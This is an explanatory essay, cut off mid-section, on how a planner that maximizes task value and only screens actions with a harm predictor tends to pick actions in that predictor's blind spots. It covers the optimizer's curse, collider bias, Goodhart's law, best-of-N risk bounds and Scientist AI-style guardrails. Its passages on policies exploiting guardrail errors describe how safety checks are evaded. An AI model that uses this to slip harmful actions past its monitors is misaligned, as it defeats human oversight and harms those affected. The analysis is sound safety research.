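# How a planner searching for task success finds the blind spots of its harm predictor

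## A planner that proposes and a predictor that screens

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, moving a robot or changing a machine's settings. Most current agents use a large language model to choose their actions, and often the same model also judges whether an action is acceptable. Some safety proposals separate these jobs. A planner generates possible actions and ranks them by how well they would serve the task. A separate model, the harm predictor, estimates how much harm each action would do, and a fixed rule, the screen, discards any action whose estimate is too high. The literature also calls the planner a proposer, generator or policy, and often calls the predictor and screen together a guardrail.

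Suppose an agent has to cut the electricity bill of a refrigerated food warehouse. It controls the compressors hour by hour, and power costs less at night. Under the two-part design, the agent would work as follows.

1. The planner generates a number of candidate schedules, N, for the coming days and works out the task value of each, written v. Here v is the saving on the bill.
2. The predictor takes each candidate and returns its predicted harm, written ĥ. Here ĥ is the estimated probability that food spoils.
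3. The screen rejects every candidate whose ĥ exceeds a threshold, say 0.05.
4. The agent carries out the remaining candidate with the highest v. If no candidate remains, it falls back on a default, such as the operators' usual settings.

The agent maximizes v subject to a ceiling on ĥ. Below the ceiling, predicted harm doesn't affect its choice. It will choose a schedule with an estimated risk of 0.049 over one with an estimated risk of 0.001 if the first saves a few cents more.

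Existing systems vary the last step. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that sends a blocked action back to the language model for revision and then checks the new version, so candidates arrive one at a time rather than in a batch. *EMBGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to agents that act in physical surroundings. At each step, the guardrail receives the proposed action and a camera image from just before it, and classifies the action as risky or not. When it flags an action as risky, it also identifies the hazard, which the agent can use to propose a different action.

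Zhao and colleagues found that on digital office work, their gate raised the score for adherence to safety rules for all four language models in the main comparison. For GLM-5.3-Flash, that score rose from 64.4 to 74.5 out of 100, while the task-completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Averaged over the models, each task required processing about six times as much text as without prediction. On household tasks, the share of tasks with a confirmed safe success rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. Zhao and colleagues did not test a planner that compares many candidates and keeps the most valuable one.

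### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for the split in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose Scientist AI, a system whose only task is to explain and predict. It has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain a set of observations and weights each theory by how well it fits them and how simple it is. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate how probable Y is, given X.

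To act as a guardrail for another AI, the system would first generate plausible readings of a safety rule, since a rule such as "keep the food cold" has several. It would then estimate the probability that the other AI's proposed action violates at least one of them. If that probability exceeded a threshold, the guardrail would block the action, and a simpler system with narrower powers may take over. Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so that the guarded system cannot easily get around it. They expect early versions to be ordinary language models with extra training, and later ones to be predictors built from scratch.

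Using a second agent to check the first is risky because the second may have its own stake in getting an action approved. The 2025 paper lists three components of agency, which are affordances (the range of things a system can do), intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and argues that the dangers of uncontrolled agents require all three. Predicting harm takes intelligence but not a preference about what happens. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier that has learned only to match observed frequencies has no goal, so a predictor of that kind has no stake in getting an action approved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, the lead author Yoshua Bengio compared a guardrail made from a model that may be dishonest to a prison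 guard open to corruption.

A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), turns the absence of goals into a condition on training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset and a prior, meaning the probabilities it starts from, and no training signal may depend on what a prediction would bring about in the world. Any planning the system needs happens in separate code that people can audit. The screen in this version compares the log-odds of each harm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the harm's probability, with and without the action. It withholds the action if acting raises the log-odds by more than a set amount. If food spoils with a probability of 1% under the usual settings and 2% under a new schedule, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, using natural logarithms.

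Honesty in this sense does not mean being right. The 2026 paper says as much: an honest predictor can err because it had too little data, a poor prior or too little computation. Its safety argument concerns predictors that would underestimate harm in a coordinated way, as if in pursuit of a hidden goal, and it sets aside harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards. The split therefore deals with a guard that has motives of its own, and ordinary error remains. (A variant of the screen that uses a Bayesian bound on harm in place of a plain estimate tries to deal with some of that error.)

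### When a harmful schedule passes

True harm, h, is the harm an action would really do, on the same scale as ĥ. The prediction error, e, is ĥ minus h. A positive error makes an action look more dangerous than it is, which may cost the warehouse some savings. A negative error makes an action look safer than it is, and the action passes if the error brings ĥ under the threshold.

Suppose the warehouse's predictor learned from several years of operators' settings, which kept the store between 2 and 4 °C. Within that narrow band, more food spoiled in the weeks when the daily average was higher, so the predictor came to rely on the average. The planner then finds a schedule that no operator ever tried. It chills the store to −1 °C overnight, when power is cheap, then switches the compressors off in the morning and lets the temperature climb to 7 °C by evening. The average is still 3 °C. But bacteria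 multiply much faster at 7 °C than at 3 °C, and the slow growth in the cold hours does not make up for it, so the food spoils after some days.

The figures below are invented, with the threshold at 0.05.

| Schedule | Saving on the bill (v) | Predicted risk of spoilage (ĥ) | True risk (h) | Error (e) | Result of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3 °C | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Passes |
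| Mild night cooling, 2 to 4 °C | 6% | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 | Passes |
| Wide swing, −1 to 7 °C | 22% | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.58 | Passes; highest v among those left |
| Steady 8 °C | 30% | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | Fails |

The screen blocks the steady 8 °C schedule, which would save the most, because that schedule raises the average temperature. But it passes the wide-swing schedule, which the agent carries out because it saves the most of those that passed.

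A calibration test, which checks whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, might not have given a warning. If the predictor is calibrated, about 2 in every 100 schedules that it rates at 2% lead to spoilage. But a predictor can be calibrated over a large set of schedules and still be badly wrong about part of it. Suppose it rates 1,000 schedules at 2%, and 20 of them spoil the food, as calibration predicts. If 15 of those 20 are among the 25 schedules with the largest savings, the risk in that group is 60%, and a planner searching for savings will choose from it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, makes the general point that average calibration does not prove calibration on the plans that a planner selects.

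High overall accuracy is not reassuring either. Zhao and colleagues ran seven prediction models on recorded behaviour of agents and found that a model could have fairly high accuracy but poor recall, the share of risky cases it detects. When most recorded actions are safe, a model can miss many of the risky ones and still score well. Models that predicted the next step well also did not reliably predict several steps ahead, which matters for spoilage because it is a delayed harm.

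The wide swing is also an off-distribution action, unlike anything in the predictor's training data. Testing the predictor on past days held back from training will not expose the error, because none of those days includes such a swing. More logs of the usual sort would not help either. As Wang and colleagues note, a dataset may hold many observations of a situation but few outcomes for a particular action in it. They also distinguish this problem from a change in the environment. The optimization has moved the system away from its data, even though the building, the food and the weather may all be unchanged.

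### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a region of possible actions where the predictor rates harmful actions as safe. Blind spots look much alike from outside, since in each case the predictor passes a schedule and food goes bad, but they have different causes and need different repairs. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest component that went wrong. In their account of planning, they distinguish three faults that the warehouse can illustrate.

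The hazard may be missing from the specification. Suppose the warehouse asked its predictor only for the probability that the average temperature leaves the permitted range. The correct answer for the wide swing is "very low". Even a perfect model of the building and better temperature data would not help, because nobody asked about spoilage. Scientist AI partly addresses this problem by generating several readings of a rule. "Keep the food cold" might mean a limit on the average temperature, on the peak, or on the hours above 5 °C, and a guardrail that considers all three would reject the swing. It would still miss a hazard that falls outside every reading.

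In other cases, as in the table, the specification includes the hazard but the predictor underestimates it. The warehouse's specification included spoilage, but the predictor put the risk at 2% when it was actually 60%. Under the survey's rule, the fault originates in the records, which contain no wide swings. That gap makes the forecast wrong, so the schedule passes the screen and the food spoils. New data would help here if they covered the right actions.

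A predictor may also output an uncertainty estimate that the planner doesn't use. Suppose it gives the wide swing a 2% chance of harm, with an interval from 0 to 70% because it was trained on nothing similar. A screen that compares only the 2% with the threshold ignores the interval. Bengio and colleagues propose a stricter threshold wherever the estimate is uncertain, which would catch this case. Their approach depends on the predictor giving wide intervals where its estimates are likely to be wrong. The survey cites work on planning from recorded data in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. If the predictor wrongly gives the wide swing a low estimate with a narrow interval, the screen has no reason to apply a stricter threshold, and the problem is again underestimation.

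Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that a policy trained separately from its guardrail, and much smarter than it, could find proposals that the guardrail judges wrongly, much as jailbreaks do with chatbots. He thinks no imperfect guardrail can win a fully adversarial contest. He suggests rejecting proposals when the guardrail's estimate is too uncertain, and training the policy and guardrail together so that the policy does not learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. He had in mind a policy that learns to anticipate the guardrail's decisions, perhaps from a record of past rejections.

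The warehouse planner has no such record. It searches for savings and uses no information about the predictor. If the predictor's errors were unrelated to savings, the planner would encounter them about as often as they occur in a random sample of approved schedules. If the largest savings tend to come with the largest underestimates of harm, it will encounter them more often. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. There is little direct evidence. Among the studies they cite, Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans a planner selects from its predictions. Does searching for value alone make cases like the spoiled food more common than the predictor's test results suggest?

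## Choosing the best candidate that passes the screen

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the warehouse planner compares three schedules, each of which would actually cut the bill by 10%. Its estimates of the saving are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The planner picks the schedule with the highest estimate. Over many such choices, the winning estimate averages 13.4%, but the chosen schedule saves only 10%, because the planner tends to pick whichever schedule it has overestimated.

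James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. They found that when three options have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess grows with the number of options, to 1.03 standard deviations for four and 1.54 for ten. Ten equal schedules would therefore produce a winning estimate of about 16%.

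*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not assume a normal distribution. It compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate must be at least as high as the best option's, or it would not have won, and its true value can be no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

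The effect is weaker when the options differ a lot, because errors then rarely determine which one is chosen. But it weakens more slowly than the 2006 article reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a column of figures that a simulation error had made too small. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is truly the best 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the planner's estimate of the night-time price of power is wrong, its estimates for all the schedules that cool at night are wrong in much the same way, so the error gives none of them an advantage over the others.

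Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose experience suggests that schedules of this kind save 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points in true savings. The planner's errors still have a standard deviation of 4 points. Bayes' rule then gives each estimate a weight of 3²/(3² + 4²), or 0.36, so a schedule with an estimated saving of 20% has an expected saving of 10 + 0.36 × (20 − 10), or 13.6%. If the planner ranks schedules by these revised figures, and the assumptions behind them are correct, the chosen schedule will on average save as much as predicted.

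When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers the highest figures but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some are noisier than others, it can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the correction, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, with almost no error. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. The box labelled 50 is still the better pick.

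The remedy's weak point is the prior, the distribution of true values assumed before seeing the estimates. Ben-Haim asks where it is supposed to come from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which proposes a correction for large-scale use, warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection.

### Maximizing value while only screening harm

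The warehouse agent ranks schedules by v, so its savings will tend to fall short of its estimates. This shortfall costs money but doesn't spoil food. Harm affects the choice only through the screen. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study a formally similar rule, which picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those with a low enough estimated chance of exceeding a cost budget. Whether such a rule favours actions with underestimated harm depends on how value, harm and prediction error vary together.

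In a small model, a candidate's value, v, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 1 candidate in 44 has a value of 2 or more, and 1 in 740 has a value of 3 or more. True harm, h, is here a score rather than a probability, and a candidate is harmful if its score is above 0. For the warehouse, the score might be the growth of bacteria relative to a permitted limit. The predictor's estimate is ĥ = h + e, where the error e is normal with variance 0.25. The screen passes every candidate with ĥ at or below 0.

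- **Case A:** Harm is unrelated to value. It has mean 0 and variance 0.75, and e is independent of both.
- **Case B:** More valuable candidates tend to be more harmful. Here h = 0.5v + u, where u is random variation with variance 0.75. The error is still independent of v.
- **Case C:** Harm is the same as in case B, but the error also falls by 0.5v, so the predictor underestimates the harm of valuable candidates.

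The table shows, for three levels of value, the share of passing candidates that are harmful and the average number of draws the planner needs to find a passing candidate with at least that value. It also shows the harmful share among all passing candidates.

| Case | Harmful at v = 0 | Harmful at v = 2 | Harmful at v = 3 | Harmful over all v | Draws for v ≥ 2 | Draws for v ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
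| A | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 90 | 1,500 |
| B | 17% | 41% | 55% | 15% | 360 | 14,000 |
| C | 17% | 75% | 92% | 23% | 90 | 1,500 |

Case A is the favourable case for the two-part design. Half of all candidates are harmful before screening, and one in six of those that pass are harmful, whatever their value. A planner that searches longer therefore finds larger savings at the same risk.

In case B, candidates with v = 2 have an average harm score of 1, and 88% of them are harmful before screening. Out of every 100, about 16 pass the screen, and between 6 and 7 of those are harmful, which gives the 41% in the table. At v = 3, only about 7 in 100 pass, and more than half of those are harmful. The screen still removes most of the harmful candidates and makes the planner search much longer for a valuable one that passes. But a planner with enough computing time can do 14,000 draws, and the candidate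 it finds is then more likely to be harmful than not.

Case C is worse on both counts. The predictor's errors exactly cancel the extra harm at higher values, so ĥ has the same distribution at every level of v, and half of all candidates pass at each level. At v = 3, the harmful share is 96% before screening and 92% afterwards. The planner also reaches such candidates about ten times faster than in case B. The wide-swing schedule follows the same pattern, with a large saving and a large underestimate of spoilage. Case C requires some reason for the predictor to underestimate harm more as value rises, such as a lack of training data on unusual schedules.

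A test on a random sample of passing candidates would give little warning. It would find 17% harmful in case A, 15% in case B and 23% in case C. Case B would look slightly safer than case A, although its most valuable passing candidates are about three times as likely to be harmful.

### How the screen links value and error

In case B, the predictor's errors are unrelated to value across all candidates, but they are related to value among those that pass. A candidate passes if 0.5v + u + e is at or below 0, so if v is high, u and e must together be low enough to offset it. A low u means the candidate is less harmful than most candidates of its value, and a low e means the predictor underestimated its harm. Usually both contribute. The average error is zero at every value before screening, but among passing candidates it is therefore −0.20 at v = 0, −0.38 at v = 2 and −0.48 at v = 3.

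Statisticians call this pattern collider bias. Two unrelated quantities become related when we look only at cases selected on a combination of them. In the warehouse, a schedule that saves a great deal and still passes the screen may be unusually good, or the predictor may have made a mistake. A mistake becomes the more plausible explanation as the saving grows.

The bias arises even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse a rule that accepts a single proposal only if its measured effect is positive. If the proposal's true effect is one standard deviation of the measurement error below zero, the error averages zero over all measurements of that proposal, but among the measurements that lead the rule to accept it, the error averages about 1.53 standard deviations in its favour. For the screen in case B, which has an error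 standard deviation of 0.5, a candidate with a true harm of 0.5 would pass about 16% of the time. When it did, the predictor would have underestimated its harm by about 0.76 on average.

Some underestimation among the passing candidates is therefore unavoidable with a noisy predictor. It occurs in case A too, where the average error is −0.20 at every value, but in case B it grows with value. The planner chooses by value, so it picks from the group where the underestimation is largest.

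### Correcting the screen for value

The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse also works here, but it has to use the candidate's value as well as its predicted harm. In case B, a candidate with value v has an expected harm of 0.5v before the predictor has examined it. Harm varies around that figure with variance 0.75, and the predictor's error has variance 0.25. The prediction therefore gets a weight of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25), or 0.75, and the expected harm given both numbers is:

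0.5v + 0.75 × (ĥ − 0.5v) = 0.75ĥ + 0.125v

This is at or below 0 when ĥ is at or below −v/6. To pass the corrected screen, a candidate with v = 2 would need a prediction of −0.33 or lower, and one with v = 3 would need −0.5 or lower. For a candidate of average value, the threshold stays at 0.

Hu and Tang derive the same kind of threshold for accepting changes to an AI system. When errors are independent, they accept the best-measured change only if its measured gain exceeds −μ × e²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, e² is the variance of the measurement error, and s² is the variance of the true effects. If most proposals make things worse, μ is negative, so a change needs a clear measured gain to be accepted. For harm in case B, μ is 0.5v, e² is 0.25 and s² is 0.75, so the threshold is −v/6. Most of the valuable candidates are harmful, so the screen should require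 stronger evidence before passing one.

The corrected threshold lowers the harmful share from 41% to 26% at v = 2, and from 55% to 29% at v = 3. It does not bring the share down to 17%, because it limits the expected harm score and not the chance that the score is above 0. A candidate exactly on the threshold has a 50% chance of being harmful. To keep the chance of harm at or below 5% for every candidate, the warehouse would need ĥ at or below −0.95 − v/6. The constant depends on how much risk the warehouse accepts, but the v/6 term stays the same.

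The correction also raises the average number of draws needed to find a good candidate, from 360 to about 720 for a value of 2 or more, and from 14,000 to about 48,000 for 3 or more. It rejects some harmless candidates because a screen that uses only ĥ and v can't distinguish them from harmful ones with the same values.

In case C, the same reasoning gives a much stricter threshold, −2v/3. The results are exactly those of the corrected screen in case B, because adding 0.5v back to ĥ removes the error that depends on value. Once the screen takes value into account, the predictions in case C are therefore as informative as those in case B. But to make this correction, the designers would have to know that the error falls with value, and by how much. They could not learn this from the predictions alone, which look the same at every level of v, so they would need to observe the true harm of at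 least some valuable candidates.

### Average calibration and calibration given value

Smith and Winkler traced the optimizer's curse to the difference between two meanings of "unbiased". A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes them calling the issue one of "proper conditioning". Estimates can be right on average across options that share the same true value. But the person choosing knows only the estimates, so they need to know the average true value of options that share the same estimate.

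The predictor in case B is unbiased in the first sense but not the second. Among all candidates with a given ĥ, true harm averages 0.8ĥ. Multiplying every prediction by 0.8 would make the predictor calibrated on average. But the same candidates would pass the screen, because 0.8ĥ is at or below 0 exactly when ĥ is, and 41% of those with v = 2 would still be harmful.

A candidate with v = 2 and an original prediction of −0.2 gets a recalibrated harm prediction of −0.16. This is the correct average over all candidates with the same original prediction, but most of them have a v much lower than 2. The planner chooses from the few with v = 2, whose true harm averages +0.10, so the recalibrated prediction has the wrong sign for them.

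A predictor avoids this problem if it is also calibrated given value, meaning that among all candidates with the same value v and prediction ĥ, true harm averages ĥ. The screen uses only ĥ, and the planner compares the passing candidates only by v. If candidates are independent of one another, a candidate's selection therefore gives no information about its error beyond what v and ĥ already give, and the chosen candidate's harm equals its prediction on average. This holds for any number of candidates. It also holds if the planner generates more or fewer high-value candidates, as long as the relation between value, prediction and harm stays the same.

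The requirement extends to anything else that influences the choice. If the planner also prefers schedules that start the compressors less often, the predictor must also be right given the number of starts. When candidates share errors, one candidate's prediction may carry information about another's. Hu and Tang's full formula handles this by adjusting each candidate's estimate for the batch's average score. An unexpectedly high average suggests that some common error has raised all the scores.

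A harm predictor doesn't need to receive v as a separate input, because the full description of a schedule already determines what it would save. A predictor that gave the correct probability of spoilage for each schedule, given everything in its description, would also be correct given the saving. Predictors trained on limited data only approximate that probability.

### What recent work on the winner's curse adds

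Researchers who study experiments and business decisions usually call the same effect the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize. Several papers from 2026 examine how well ordinary checks protect against it.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at studies that fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then calculate the improvement with a model of the same type. They found 55 such papers in ten years of *Management Science* in which the new policy's true outcome was unknown. All but two measured the improvement with a model's predictions. Of those 53, 25 defended this by citing the model's accuracy and seven by citing its calibration.

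They show with a simple example why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose an outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment until the treatment reaches 99% of its maximum, then drops sharply to zero. A straight line fits nearly all of this curve very well, but it predicts the best result at the maximum, so a planner that relies on it will choose the one treatment where the true outcome is zero. The predicted outcome there is 99.5% of the best achievable one. More data would not help, because a straight line cannot follow the drop. They admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but argue that problems with many variables leave more room for errors of this kind.

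In a second example, the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. An agency places refugees in two cities, A and B, and language skill helps people find work equally in both. If nearly everyone in the records went to B, the agency cannot tell from them whether skill helps everywhere or only in B. Statisticians often add a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Here, the penalty leads the model to attribute half of the benefit to skill in general and half to skill in B. The model then wrongly predicts that people with below-average skill would do better in A, so sending them there looks like a gain. A new model trained on fresh records makes the same mistake, so it appears to confirm the gain.

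Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation on the scale of real refugee placement. They trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more to 43 locations. They built the data so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The models still predicted gains of around 60%, comparable with the 22 to 75% claimed in published studies of refugee placement. The size of the false gain varied with the type of model and the details of the simulation. The result shows that the usual method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists. It does not show that the published gains are false, and a group behind one of those studies has since produced estimates that don't depend on a predictive model.

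The planners in these examples maximize the same estimate that contains the errors, whereas the warehouse planner maximizes savings and uses the harm predictor only to screen schedules. The effect on harm should therefore be weaker unless value and error are linked. But the distinction between random and systematic error still applies. Suppose the warehouse trains a second harm predictor on separate records and passes only schedules that both predictors accept. This helps with random errors but does little about a mistake that both predictors learned from the same kind of records. In case B, if their errors are independent, the harmful share at v = 2 falls from 41% to about 19%. In case C, if both underestimate the harm of valuable schedules by the same amount, the share falls only from 75% to about 68%.

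Which error to correct also depends on the decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that the literature often conflates. Suppose the best schedule saves 12%, and the planner chooses one that it estimates will save 13% but that actually saves 10%. The estimate is 3 points above the chosen schedule's true saving, which they call the selective winner's curse. It is 1 point above the best available saving, which they call the global winner's curse. The 2-point difference between the two curses is the regret, the loss from not choosing the best schedule.

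In their simulations, no correction did best on all three. Leaving the estimates uncorrected worked well for choosing an option, while splitting the data between choosing and valuing gave a less biased estimate of the winner when the options were similar. Corrections can also make an estimate less precise, sometimes so much that it no longer shows whether the winner beats the existing option. The selective error matters most for a harm screen, because the screen is meant to limit the true harm of the action that the agent carries out. The warehouse might reasonably rank schedules by uncorrected savings but require a corrected estimate of spoilage.

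Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 other questions to see which changes were real improvements. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting, so the program was mostly choosing among rewrites that made the instructions worse.

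With only 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the other candidates in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. For changes accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the statistical model had predicted. The model's predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On a task involving bank customers' questions, for example, it predicted a gap of 7.0 points, but the actual gap was 12.9.

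By the end of a run in the preregistered main study, the score on the 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the program had not used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points, because more test data reduced the noise and therefore the bias. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

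The corrected acceptance rules were less successful. One used the Bayesian formula with a prior from a separate pilot run, but over whole runs it did not beat the simple rule of accepting any measured improvement. The formula is optimal for a single decision when the prior is right and the test questions are fresh, but these loops reused the same questions in every round. An instruction that had won partly by luck kept its inflated score, and later candidates had to beat that score. The researchers suggest this may have made even the simple rule more cautious, although they did not isolate the cause.

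## How the risk grows with more search

### The best-of-N bound

A base policy is a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as a model that imitates the warehouse's human operators. Suppose the planner draws N schedules from it, and the agent carries out the one with the largest saving among those that pass the screen. Let q be the probability that a single draw is harmful and passes the screen. The agent can carry out an undetected harmful schedule only if the planner draws at least one, and the probability of that is at most N × q. This bound holds however savings and prediction errors are related, even if the planner picks an undetected harmful schedule every time it draws one.

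Suppose 1% of the base policy's schedules would spoil food, and the screen passes 1% of those and 95% of the harmless ones. Then q is 1 in 10,000. The table compares the bound with two extreme cases, assuming independent draws.

| Candidates (N) | Bound (N × q) | Risk if the blind spot holds the largest savings | Risk if savings are unrelated to harm and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
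| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.01% |

In the last column, as in the earlier case A, the agent in effect picks a passing schedule at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses such a rule, which submits a random answer from those a checker accepts. False acceptances lower its success rate by at most N times the false-acceptance rate. With few candidates, the rule therefore does almost as well as it would if the checker never accepted a wrong answer. With many, its success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right.

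The bound is tight only for blind spots at the very top of the ranking. If we rank all candidates by saving, with the blocked ones at the bottom, a candidate that ranks above a fraction u of the others is N × u^(N−1) times as likely to be chosen from N draws as from one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for best-of-N selection. For N = 100, the factor is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile, 0.6 at the 95th and 0.003 at the 90th. If the blind spot contains only schedules near the 90th percentile, a planner that compares 100 candidates will almost never choose one of them.

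The bound also applies to each decision separately, so the bounds add up over repeated decisions. Even if q were 1 in a million, an agent that chose the best of 100 schedules every day for a year would have a bound of 3.65% for the whole year.

### Errors with light and heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between M and G. They ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M.

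How the risk grows with more search depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. If the discrepancy ξ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, about 1 draw in 740 exceeds 3, and 1 in a billion exceeds 6. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, a power law, 1 draw in 27 exceeds 3 and 1 in 216 exceeds 6. The largest of a million draws is typically about 5 for the normal distribution and around 100 for the power law. A tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as the power law's does, is called heavy.

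When G and ξ are independent and both normal, G keeps rising with M, though the correlation between G and M among the top candidates falls towards zero extremely slowly. When G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential, G rises and then levels off, so further selection no longer increases it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

If ξ follows a power law, G rises at first and then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate. A candidate with a low G needs a larger discrepancy to reach a given M, and under a power law, larger discrepancies also overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to candidates with a low G. This is the strong form, in which selection does damage. The damage can begin when the selected fraction falls below roughly the ratio of ξ's standard deviation to G's, which is 14% for a measure that correlates 0.99 with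 its goal. It began only at about the top 1 in 4 million in an example where G also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than ξ. If G has the thicker tail, the measure becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring candidates.

Dependence between G and ξ can make the result of maximizing M much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which ξ averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, yet maximizing M drives G down without limit. The tail of ξ is thickest where G is lowest, so the worst candidates get the highest values of M. They also simulate a choice among 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimates how addictive the content is but has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

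Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and define the outcomes by where G ends up:

- **No Goodhart:** M stays correlated with G, and G rises to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero, but G still rises to its maximum.
- **Weak:** G stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** G falls to its minimum.

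Under these definitions, the earlier power-law example counts as weak, because G returns to its average and not to its minimum.

When G and ξ are jointly normal, the average G among candidates with M above a high threshold m is close to m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the outcome is benign if a is larger than b. Otherwise, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so selecting for higher M steadily lowers the average G, even though neither G nor ξ has a heavy tail.

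Their other example is strong. G is exponential, and ξ has a power-law tail and tends to be large when G is small. Here a thinner tail makes the average G fall faster as the threshold on M rises. Doubling the threshold divides the average G by 4 if the density of ξ falls as 1/x³, and by 16 if it falls as 1/x⁵. The form of the dependence between G and ξ can therefore matter as much as the thickness of the tail.

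### From a maximized score to a screen

These results concern a planner that maximizes M. The warehouse planner only has to keep predicted harm under a threshold, so the results about extreme values of M do not apply in case A, where savings are unrelated to harm and error.

They do apply if average harm rises with savings, as in case B. Suppose that schedules with a given saving have an average harm score of m, where the limit is 0. Here G is how much safer a schedule is than that average, and ξ is how much the predictor underestimates its harm. A schedule passes only if G + ξ reaches the threshold m, but it is harmless only if G alone does. As the planner finds larger savings, m rises, so a schedule that passes can be harmful even if G has also risen, because G may still be less than m.

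An outcome that is benign when a score is maximized can become steadily more harmful when schedules only have to pass a screen. With the normal distributions of case B, schedules that only just pass have an average G of 0.75m. The remaining 0.25m is harm above the limit, and it grows with savings. In the weak case, G stops rising, so each further increase in m adds an equal amount of harm to the schedules that pass. In the strong case, G falls as m rises, and the schedules that pass become more harmful than the average for their savings.

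The tail of the predictor's error distribution also determines how long the planner must search to find a harmful schedule that passes the screen. Schedules with a high m rarely pass when the errors are normal, as in case B, but pass far more often when the errors follow a power law. If the predictor never underestimates harm by more than a fixed amount, no schedule whose true harm exceeds the screen's threshold by more than that amount can pass, however long the planner searches.

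### Large failures from small departures

Developers often try to limit these problems by keeping a new policy close to the base policy. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(P/Q) over the new policy's actions, where P and Q are an action's probabilities under the new and base policies. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 for N = 2 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

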